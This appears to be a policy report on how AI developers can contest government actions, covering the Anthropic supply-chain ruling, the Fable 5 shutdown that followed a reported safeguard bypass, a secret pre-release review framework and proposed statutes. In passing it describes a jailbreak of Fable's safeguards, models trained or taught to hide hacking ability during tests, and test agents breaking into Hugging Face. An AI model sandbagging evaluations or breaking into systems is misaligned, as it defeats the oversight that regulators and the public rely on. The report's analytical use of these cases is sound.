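A test could have settled part of this disagreement. The department could have given Claude the tasks it planned to use it for and counted the refusals, and Anthropic could have disputed the tasks or the count. The test would not have shown whether Anthropic might later interpret its contract as forbidding a new mission.

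### How far the judges deferred

The majority held that judges owe the department "more deference" on assessments of national security, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A sound reason for deference is that judges know little about military operations and would not bear the consequences if a system failed during one.

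The majority also read § 4713 broadly. Anthropic argued that a supply chain risk requires bad intent, but Katsas took "manipulate" to mean only skilful control, so the department could act on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception, whereas Anthropic had put its restrictions openly in its contracts. She objected that the majority's reading would cover any contractor able to enforce terms the department found too restrictive. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). Her dissent did not address due process.

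Notice is less useful to a supplier under the broad reading, which requires only that the company control what its product will do. Anthropic had already admitted this control, so an earlier reply might have changed nothing. If bad intent were required, a company could answer with evidence of its conduct.

The D.C. Circuit was even more deferential in *Lee v. Garland*, also written by Katsas. It held that courts could not hear even a constitutional challenge to the loss of a security clearance, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* describes. Anthropic, by contrast, got a ruling on its constitutional claims.

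Only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under § 4713, so Lin's judgment does not lift Anthropic's § 4713 designation, and the two outcomes can stand together. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in November. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction within a week, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026).

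### Whether a developer has a right to release a model

Anthropic could compete for federal work in February and had lost that right by early March. A developer asking permission to release a new model has a weaker claim, because it has never had that permission, and a hope of approval is not an entitlement. A drug company owns the compound it invents but has no right to sell the drug until a regulator approves it. A legislature could treat AI models the same way.

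A developer's right to a certificate would depend largely on how the law was worded. If a statute said that an agency "shall certify" any model that scores below 20 on a named test of help with weapons, a developer whose model scored 22 could argue that the correct score was 18 and that the law therefore entitled it to a certificate, much as anyone who scored 30 was entitled to 40 hours under Hale's programme. If the statute instead said that the agency "may certify" a model whose release would serve the public interest, the developer would not be entitled to a certificate even with an undisputed score of 18.

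The claim would be uncertain even under the first statute, because the US Supreme Court has avoided deciding whether people applying for a benefit can have the same entitlement as people already receiving it. The contrast also gives agencies a reason to keep their criteria vague, because doing so makes them less likely to owe anyone a hearing. A published threshold is better for developers and easier for outsiders to check.

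If no law requires approval, the developer is in a stronger position, because a company can normally sell software without permission. *Ralls* helps a developer that has already released its model. The government argued that Ralls had bought the wind farm companies knowing that the president might undo the purchase, but the court held that Ralls had a protected interest because it already owned them. A developer that had trained but not released a model would have to argue that the freedom to release it was a protected liberty.

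A developer could also bring a stigma-plus claim if officials publicly call its model dangerous. As Garcia explained, the company must also lose a legal right or be broadly shut out of its trade. A developer that can still sell its other models would struggle to show that it had been shut out. An automatic ban from federal contracts would be enough, as it was for Hesai.

A court that finds a protected interest must still decide how much process is due. The government can argue that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies. The developer can answer that rivals may overtake its model within months, so a long appeal would harm it nearly as much as a refusal. Both concerns favour a quick exchange of evidence before the final decision. While the model remains unreleased, officials can disclose their unclassified evidence and read the developer's reply without exposing the public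 to the model, so they could seldom claim that they had to act before hearing from the developer.

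## The Fable 5 shutdown and the secret US framework for testing AI models

In June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting its supply-chain designation in court, the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign users from its two most powerful models. The order followed a kind of test, in which researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. But officials published none of the evidence, and Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account. By August, the government had finished a framework for reviewing new models before release. It has kept the framework secret, including the score it uses to decide which models are covered.

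### The June 12 order

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks, and had restricted access to Mythos 5, a related, more capable model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic expected people to find narrower methods and planned to detect these by monitoring how customers used the model.

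Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. It ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a non-profit's later lawsuit over government records. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. The UK's AI Security Institute was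 evaluating the models at the time and lost access too, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The institute was one of the few independent bodies that could have checked how serious the weakness was.

In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, DW reported. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5. He also wrote on X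 that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported for Fortune.

These terms set no threshold, so another developer could not learn from them how serious a weakness must be before the government shuts a model down, or how much a developer must fix to restore it.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Both sides accepted that someone had got past Fable's safeguards, but they disagreed about what this allowed an attacker to do. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a weakness serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. An unnamed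 official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the method gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

Anthropic answered that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without anyone bypassing their safeguards. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. Anthropic did not say in its statement whether officials had first asked it for a fix. It may well have refused to make one because it thought the weakness was trivial, in which case both accounts of the talks could be broadly true.

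A test could have settled much of this. Suppose testers give several models the same 100 hacking tasks, from easy to very hard. These invented results show what each side's account would predict:

| Model | Tasks solved if Anthropic is right | Tasks solved if officials are right |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, safeguards working | 10 | 10 |
| Fable 5, safeguards bypassed | 32 | 78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 | 30 |
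| Mythos 5 | 80 | 80 |

In the first column, an attacker who gets past Fable's safeguards gains almost nothing, because GPT-5.5 is nearly as useful. In the second, the attacker gets something close to Mythos 5. But if all 100 tasks were easy, every model might solve nearly all of them, and the weakness would look harmless even if officials were right. Anthropic's evidence has this limitation. Other models could find the same simple flaws, so the demonstration itself revealed nothing new, but someone using the same method on harder targets might have got further.

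The comparison would also have shown whether the government was treating Anthropic like its competitors. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. This difference in treatment is hard to justify if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, but it was consistent if officials were right that GPT-5.5 posed a smaller risk.

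The public could not tell which account was correct. The government released no test results and identified no specific threat, and Amazon declined to share details of its discussions with officials. The government's letter to Anthropic gave no specifics either, so it would fail the standard that the Houston court applied to teachers, who were entitled to enough detail to show an error. Anthropic had to infer the likely grounds from a report it believed had led to the order.

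The government had a stronger case for urgency than in the supply-chain dispute. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, and an attacker who learned the method might have used it that night. This could justify acting before a hearing, but it does not explain why the government gave no written reasons, since by the official's own account the two sides had already been talking for hours.

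### Export controls on a running model

The government did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thought it was most likely relying on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as physical goods. Under them, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule usually needs. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

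How well the law fits depends on what the department was controlling. It fits most clearly if the department was controlling the model's weights, the billions of numbers that would let someone run their own copy. But customers never receive Fable's weights, because the model runs on servers and sends back only its answers. A control on the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the people needed to fix the weakness. If the department was instead controlling dangerous answers, such as help with an attack, the central question would be how strong the safeguards were. The broadest possibility is that any use of the model by a foreigner counts as an export, but this is doubtful because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives had passed a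 bill to extend them to remote access.

Anyone challenging the order would need to know which of these theories the government relied on. Evidence about GPT-5.5 would be relevant if the order was about dangerous answers, but much less so if it covered all foreign use regardless of risk.

No judge ruled on any of this. On June 23 a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the export-control laws. The contract could have helped Legion show a protected interest, but the company dropped its case once the models came back, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis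 Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic did not join the suit and thanked the administration for working with it to resolve the matter.

### How a model becomes "covered"

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a system for reviewing powerful models before release. The system centres on the "covered frontier model", a model whose ability to carry out cyber operations reaches a threshold set through classified benchmarking. Under the executive order, a review would work like this:

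1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

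The public may wait longer than 30 days for the model, because the 30 days come before the partners get it and the executive order sets no time limit for their early access.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the final decision belongs to the head of an intelligence agency, not to a civilian body like NIST. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, evaluates frontier models under agreements with their developers but has no power to restrict them. The Brennan Center raised doubts about another agency setting up the tests, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had lost a third of its staff.

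The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer could learn that its model is covered without seeing the tasks, the score or the threshold. Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks and a model is covered if it solves at least 60. A model solves 58, but the marking software wrongly credits it with three more, for a score of 61. The developer could find this mistake if it saw the marked answers, but not if it were told only that the model is covered.

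Chance also affects whether a model reaches the cut-off. A model with an independent 29% chance of solving each of 200 tasks will solve 58 on average, but it will reach 60 about 40% of the time. As with Houston's teachers, a rating this close to the cut-off is weak evidence of which side the model belongs on. Several runs of the benchmark would reduce the effect of chance, and a developer that knew the score and the cut-off could ask for them.

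The government has not published the framework it built under the executive order. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it planned to share the details only with participating companies. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) recounts some of the framework's contents, as described to reporters by people briefed on White House meetings. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, without clearly defining either condition. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and which are the hardest to withdraw once a problem is found.

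During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, and the company's employees would have restricted access to it. This is probably a sensible protection against theft, but it might also prevent a developer that disputed a result from rerunning the test on its own model until the review was over.

### Whether developers can refuse

The executive order calls the framework voluntary and says it must not be read as creating a licensing requirement. Under its terms, a developer can skip the review and release its model. But any developer thinking of refusing would know that the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order.

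In late June OpenAI agreed to give its newest models only to partners vetted by the government, according to Protect Democracy. The government had asked for the limit but issued no public order.

An agreement like this is hard to challenge because the government has made no formal decision. The Houston teachers who resigned before a hearing had a similar problem. A developer that agreed to wait could try to show that officials had coerced it, but it would need evidence of threats and might not want to antagonise the people who will review its next model.

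The executive order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If a review exceeded the order's 30-day limit, the developer would have to base any lawsuit on a right from another source, such as a statute or the Constitution.

### The lawsuit for the framework

In August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that works against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the text of the framework, its legal authority, and the names of the companies taking part. It filed the requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government documents, subject to a list of exemptions. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse where AI companies and others share software vulnerabilities. The requests expressly excluded the classified benchmarks and the thresholds.

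Protect Democracy believed the framework was unclassified, partly because of what an official told Axios on August 3. The official refused to describe its contents and said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The group asked the agencies to hurry, because each new model could go through the review before anyone outside had seen the rules. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days. On September 1 the group sued that office, the White House's science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

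It also asked for an injunction requiring the agencies to hand over the records by September 30. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), by Legion's chief executive, supported the request. Legion had failed to get a ruling on the Fable order and was now helping another party find out what rules would apply to the next order.

The science office quickly released the first records, but the government had blacked out almost all of the 132 pages. Marcus (2026) published them on September 15 in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. They showed little more than the names of two officials involved in the discussions. In a court filing the same day, Protect Democracy narrowed its request.

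On October 30 the government refused to release any of the remaining records it had found, despite an agreement it had made with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages and gave the group an index describing them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out what the index contains:

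| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 records, nearly all emails, telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, and the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as that statute. The government used Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information, because it had compiled the partner lists from developers' confidential customer lists. Exemption 5 covers several privileges, including for legal advice, communications with the president and discussions before a decision.

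Some of these claims look stronger than others. A rival could use a developer's customer list, so Exemption 4 has an obvious purpose here. The draft executive order also fits Exemption 5 well, since it records officials and lawyers working out what to do. The finished framework fits less well, because the privilege for discussions before a decision generally does not protect the policy officials eventually adopt. The government may have more success with the privilege for presidential communications.

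Exemption 1 is the most puzzling, because it covers only properly classified information and the official had described the framework as unclassified. Either the official was wrong or the government classified the document later. The government had also gone over the framework with selected companies on August 4. Officials can share a secret with a contractor without making it public, but they would need to explain why a rival developer or a member of Congress could not see it.

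Even without the documents, the index shows that by June 25, more than five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were already telling developers which partners they had cleared. When the group asked for the legal authority behind the framework, the government identified only one record, a draft executive order.

Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions when it published its report on November 6.

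### What a records suit can achieve

Protect Democracy did not have to show a protected interest and, like Civio in the BOSCO case, could sue without having received a bad result itself. Legion's case ended when a model returned to the market, but Protect Democracy's would not. If it wins, every developer, customer and legislator can read the same document.

But the judge in a records suit decides only whether the agencies may withhold the records. The judge cannot reverse a decision that a model is covered or order the NSA to rescore a test. The ruling depends on whether an exemption from disclosure applies, not on whether the framework is well designed.

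A developer challenging its own result would have to show a protected interest, which may be difficult for an unreleased model. If it could show one, it could ask for more than the public can get. Under *Ralls* it would be entitled to the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to reply. Its experts might see trade secrets under a protective order, as Pickett's did with the DNA software. FOIA has no real equivalent to a protective order. A document released to one requester is normally available to everyone, so an agency has to consider what the most hostile possible reader could do with it.

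The two kinds of case also call for different records. A developer that thinks the NSA mis-marked three answers might learn from the seven-page framework who hears complaints and how quickly, but to prove the mistake it would need its model's answers and the marking rules. Protect Democracy did not ask for those. Conversely, a developer that got its model's answers back in confidence might get its score corrected without the public learning that the marking software was faulty.

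### How much needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep parts of an AI evaluation secret. Publishing a full account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer fixed the problem, and the same method might work on other models. Test tasks may involve real weaknesses in software that hospitals or banks still use. If the government published a list of the attacks it tests for, an adversary could see which ones the government had overlooked.

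The tasks also need protection because developers could train models on them. This usually raises a model's score, but in a test for dangerous abilities a developer may want a low one. If the 200 tasks in the invented benchmark leaked, a developer could train its model to fail them. The score might drop from 80 to 15, below the threshold of 60, while the model remained just as good at attacking other software. Leaked tasks could also hurt an honest developer. If its model had picked up the solutions from the internet, it might score high enough to need a review despite having little real skill.

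These arguments support keeping the test tasks and any unfixed weakness secret, but they do much less to justify withholding the framework. A seven-page document is unlikely to contain many test tasks, and no one could train a model to evade a rule about how long a review lasts. The Atlantic Council accepts that some technical details may have to stay classified, but argues that companies need to see a standard to plan around it.

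Protect Democracy adds that secrecy makes the tests worse. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed reports about six weeks later. Other researchers could learn from those reports, but could not find out whether the government's review would catch a similar failure. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that keeping the rules among a few powerful people invites corruption and avoidable mistakes. Nobody has shown that officials chose trusted partners for corrupt reasons, but excluded companies have no criteria for checking the choice.

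The threshold is a harder case. A developer that knows the cut-off but not the tasks has little to train on. But one that had built a good imitation of the benchmark could weaken its model just enough to score 59. If it did this by removing some of the model's hacking ability, the threshold would have served its purpose. If it taught the model to hide that ability during tests, unseen tasks would be a better defence than a secret threshold, since the developer could aim for a much lower score.

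Officials can also share information with a developer without making it public. Anthropic had already reviewed a demonstration of the method used against Fable 5, so a confidential written account would have revealed little new to the company. Anthropic would have learned from it which result worried the government, and its engineers could have either reproduced that result or shown that it was wrong.

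## What laws and bills let an AI developer contest

Anthropic got Fable 5 back by negotiating, but the terms gave it no clearer way to contest a second shutdown. In its letter lifting the controls, the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change" but gave no criteria or procedure for doing so, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). On August 3, five senators asked the administration how a company could challenge such a restriction. A European Union statute covers part of this question, but the United States has only draft bills and proposals.

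### A model that may have to come offline today

A hypothetical emergency helps to compare these laws and bills. Thousands of businesses use a model called Kestrel. On a Monday, an outside evaluator finds a way past its safeguards and uses it in 100 simulated attacks on hospital computers. Scoring software marks 40 of the attacks as successful, and officials fear that criminals will find the same method within days.

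But suppose the software counted 28 failed attacks as successes. Kestrel's real score is then 12, about the same as a rival model that anyone can use. Kestrel's developer could discover this in a day if it saw the marked answers. A good procedure would quickly either take Kestrel offline if the score of 40 is right or expose the mistake if it is wrong.

Three texts set out at least part of a procedure. The first is the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024. The second is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives. It proposes regular audits by licensed organisations. The third is a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which became public in October 2026. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises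 it.

| | EU AI Act | Great American AI Act (June draft) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The European Commission | An auditor assesses the developer, and a court can order compliance | A federal judge in Washington |
| What the developer is told | The exact grounds | Presumably the auditor's findings | The government's case to the judge |
| What evidence it may see | Its file, minus confidential material | Presumably the audit report and supporting material | Presumably what court rules allow |
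| Time to reply | At least 10 working days, unless the case is urgent | 7 days after an urgent report, 30 after a regular audit | Presumably set by the judge |
| Who hears an appeal | The EU courts | Nobody named for audit findings | Normally a federal appeals court |

### The EU AI Act

The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing them and reducing the dangers. Article 51 presumes that a model is powerful enough for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

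6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

This model is just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over it. A developer can therefore estimate where its model will fall before training, which it cannot do with the NSA's classified benchmark.

The number is a crude guide to danger. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers can arrange their training to stay under such a limit, that more efficient methods weaken it, and that cheap extra training can add abilities afterwards. Article 52 partly allows for this by letting a developer argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer can make this argument when it notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of meeting the condition. It can therefore dispute whether the measure is valid in its own case, which Houston's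 teachers could not do. But the classification stands unless the developer persuades the Commission.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. This suits a developer that has changed its model, but one that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start would do better to go to the EU courts, where the deadline is normally two months.

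Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, but must give its reasons. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could use these powers from August 2, 2026.

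Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that EU law already gave makers of ordinary products. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they impose it. If the matter is too urgent to wait, they can act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

In Kestrel's case the Commission would probably use the exception for urgency, since waiting ten working days would leave the model online for two weeks. The statement "Kestrel succeeded at 40 of 100 attacks" might count as exact grounds, but it would not show how the software had marked them. The developer's chance of finding the mistake would then depend on the Commission's file on the company, which EU law lets the company see, subject to confidentiality. The file should contain the marked answers,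 but the Commission might withhold some to protect the test.

Two other rights in the Act would not help Kestrel's developer. Article 44 covers certificates for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes some biometric systems. A certifying body that suspends or withdraws a certificate must give reasons, and there must be an appeal procedure, though the article does not specify who hears appeals or how quickly. Many high-risk systems do not need an outside certificate because their makers may do the assessment themselves.

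Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask for an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects her. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. This adds to her rights under the GDPR, but it does not entitle a developer to an explanation of its model's score.

### The draft Great American AI Act

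The American draft sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year and give it access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would license the auditors and approve their methods.

An audit would give a developer useful material. Each report must describe the auditor's methods and the records it reviewed, and the developer must keep an unredacted copy with the supporting material for five years. CAISI's director could also order another audit to "reproduce or validate" the findings. The draft doesn't let the developer demand this replication, which is the check that Houston's teachers lacked.

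The draft is less helpful to a developer that thinks the auditor is wrong. If an auditor decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report the change within seven days, and the developer then has seven days to reply. The reply must state what the developer has done or will do about the problem, and include the same auditor's opinion on whether that is enough. The developer can add that the finding is mistaken, but the draft does not require anyone else to consider the objection.

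The standard itself is also hard to dispute. Auditors must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an auditor values the expected benefits at $40 billion and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the auditor instead puts the chance at 1 in 200, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. Test results are unlikely to show which probability is right.

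Auditors would have reasons to be either too strict or too lenient. CAISI must revoke an auditor's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, but the draft has no matching rule for false alarms. However, developers hire their own auditors, so a strict one could lose customers. The draft relies on licensing and conflict-of-interest rules to counter that incentive to be lenient.

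A bad audit would not automatically take a model off the market. The audit section sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that fail to hire an auditor, give it access, report back or keep records, or that mislead officials. It does not list an unfavourable finding as a violation, although later regulations could require a developer to fix the problem. The attorney general can ask a court for an injunction to enforce the section.

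In Kestrel's case, this could take two weeks, one for the auditor to report and one for the developer to reply, and the audit rules give no official the power to switch Kestrel off in the meantime. If the score of 40 was a mistake, the delay would help, because the developer could check the marked answers while its customers still had the model. But if the score was right, hospitals would be exposed for those two weeks unless the attorney general went to court sooner or the developer acted voluntarily.

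The audit reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so an outside group that wanted to know whether auditors kept making the same mistake could not bring the kind of suit Protect Democracy did. The audit rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July. It would let the government stop the deployment of risky models, according to Bot Mutiny's account of Politico's reporting.

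### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's bill would make the government prove its case in court before blocking a model. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to ask a federal judge for an order, and no other agency could suspend a model. The department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

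According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The department would also have to make its own detailed case and could not rely on an evaluator's conclusion. The lack of deference is nearly the opposite of how the D.C. Circuit treated the Defense Department's view of Anthropic as a supplier.

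Kestrel's developer would have a good chance of exposing the marking error before losing any customers, because the government would have to defend the score of 40 before a judge. If the score was right, the outcome would depend on how fast the court could act. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in some emergencies, but the judge in this case would first need to be satisfied that the danger was imminent, which could be hard to show before anyone had attacked a hospital.

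The word "imminent" causes more trouble with biological weapons, because a model might give someone crucial help months before the weapon was ready. During those months, a judge could reasonably find that no attack was imminent. Once an attack was imminent, blocking the model would not undo the help it had already given.

The judge would also have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since the government must prove the danger to win, but the developer could argue that the harms listed in the bill deserve special attention.

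### Too weak, or too convenient for the industry

Safety advocates mostly attacked Anthropic's bill as too weak. Under the bill, evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but not get a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Hashim adds that the department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so any stronger federal rule would need another act of Congress.

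The bill would also stop states from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Hashim concludes that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. That fear was reasonable after the June shutdown, but a rule that makes arbitrary orders difficult does the same to justified ones.

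Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the House draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced models, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

Anthropic's chief executive has since proposed broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government power to hold back dangerous models. The limit on self-improvement might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A developer could use that wait to contest a test result without treating it as an emergency, if it received the result near the start.

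In a December 7 post, Amodei admitted that the October draft should not have looked like a finished bill and that its limits on state laws were too broad. He now wants federal rules mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) reproduces the post in Chinese.

Other critics think Anthropic wants too much regulation. Axios reported in December that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that companies shape the rules meant to control them, usually to their own advantage. Anthropic already employs people to test its models, so mandatory audits would cost it relatively little, while a competitor might have to build a team from nothing.

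The proposed size limits weaken this argument for small companies. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would be exempt from the House draft's audits. Anthropic's June proposal applied only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026). But the limits would not protect a company that had just grown past them. Capture could also happen more subtly, if the largest developers helped to choose the tests and chose ones that their own models pass easily.

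None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, explains that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may want to act. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto, and argues for light regulation.

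### Written findings and orders that expire

Unlike Anthropic's bill, the Atlantic Council's proposal would let officials act before going to court, but under tighter conditions than in June. Officials would publish their criteria in advance, including how to distinguish a fault that a developer can patch from a national emergency. Before suspending a model, they would have to write a finding of "broad, ongoing harm", which they would send to congressional committees within 48 hours. The developer could appeal, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

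It also calls for separating testing from enforcement. CAISI would evaluate the model, and the Commerce Department's export bureau could restrict it only on the basis of CAISI's written finding, so the bureau could not shut down a model because of a phone call from a rival or an investor.

On a strict reading of "ongoing harm", officials couldn't act against Kestrel until somebody attacked a hospital, which nobody has done yet. If the law accepted serious and likely harm instead, they could take Kestrel offline on Monday and give the developer the finding and the marked answers that evening. The developer might prove the mistake by Wednesday, and its customers would lose the model for a few days at most.

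The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 controls, which lasted under three weeks. The Atlantic Council argues that it would still have kept the order from becoming an open-ended bargaining chip. This is plausible, because a developer that knows when an order will end can hold out for better terms. But a developer with a simple marking error to correct needs a hearing within days, and a month is too long to wait.

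Requiring new evidence for a renewal is also awkward. If Kestrel's score of 40 was correct and the repair took six weeks, the original evidence would be as good on day 30 as on day 1. The law could count a fresh test as new evidence, even if the result was the same. Officials can't fairly be expected to have more than one rushed result on Monday, but a month is enough time to get a second. A second evaluator who marked the answers independently would probably also notice that 28 attacks had never worked.

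The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a model. It proposes adding mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the decision. An override could stop an abuse that affected the whole industry, but Congress is unlikely to take up a dispute over 28 wrongly marked answers.

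### Release when time runs out

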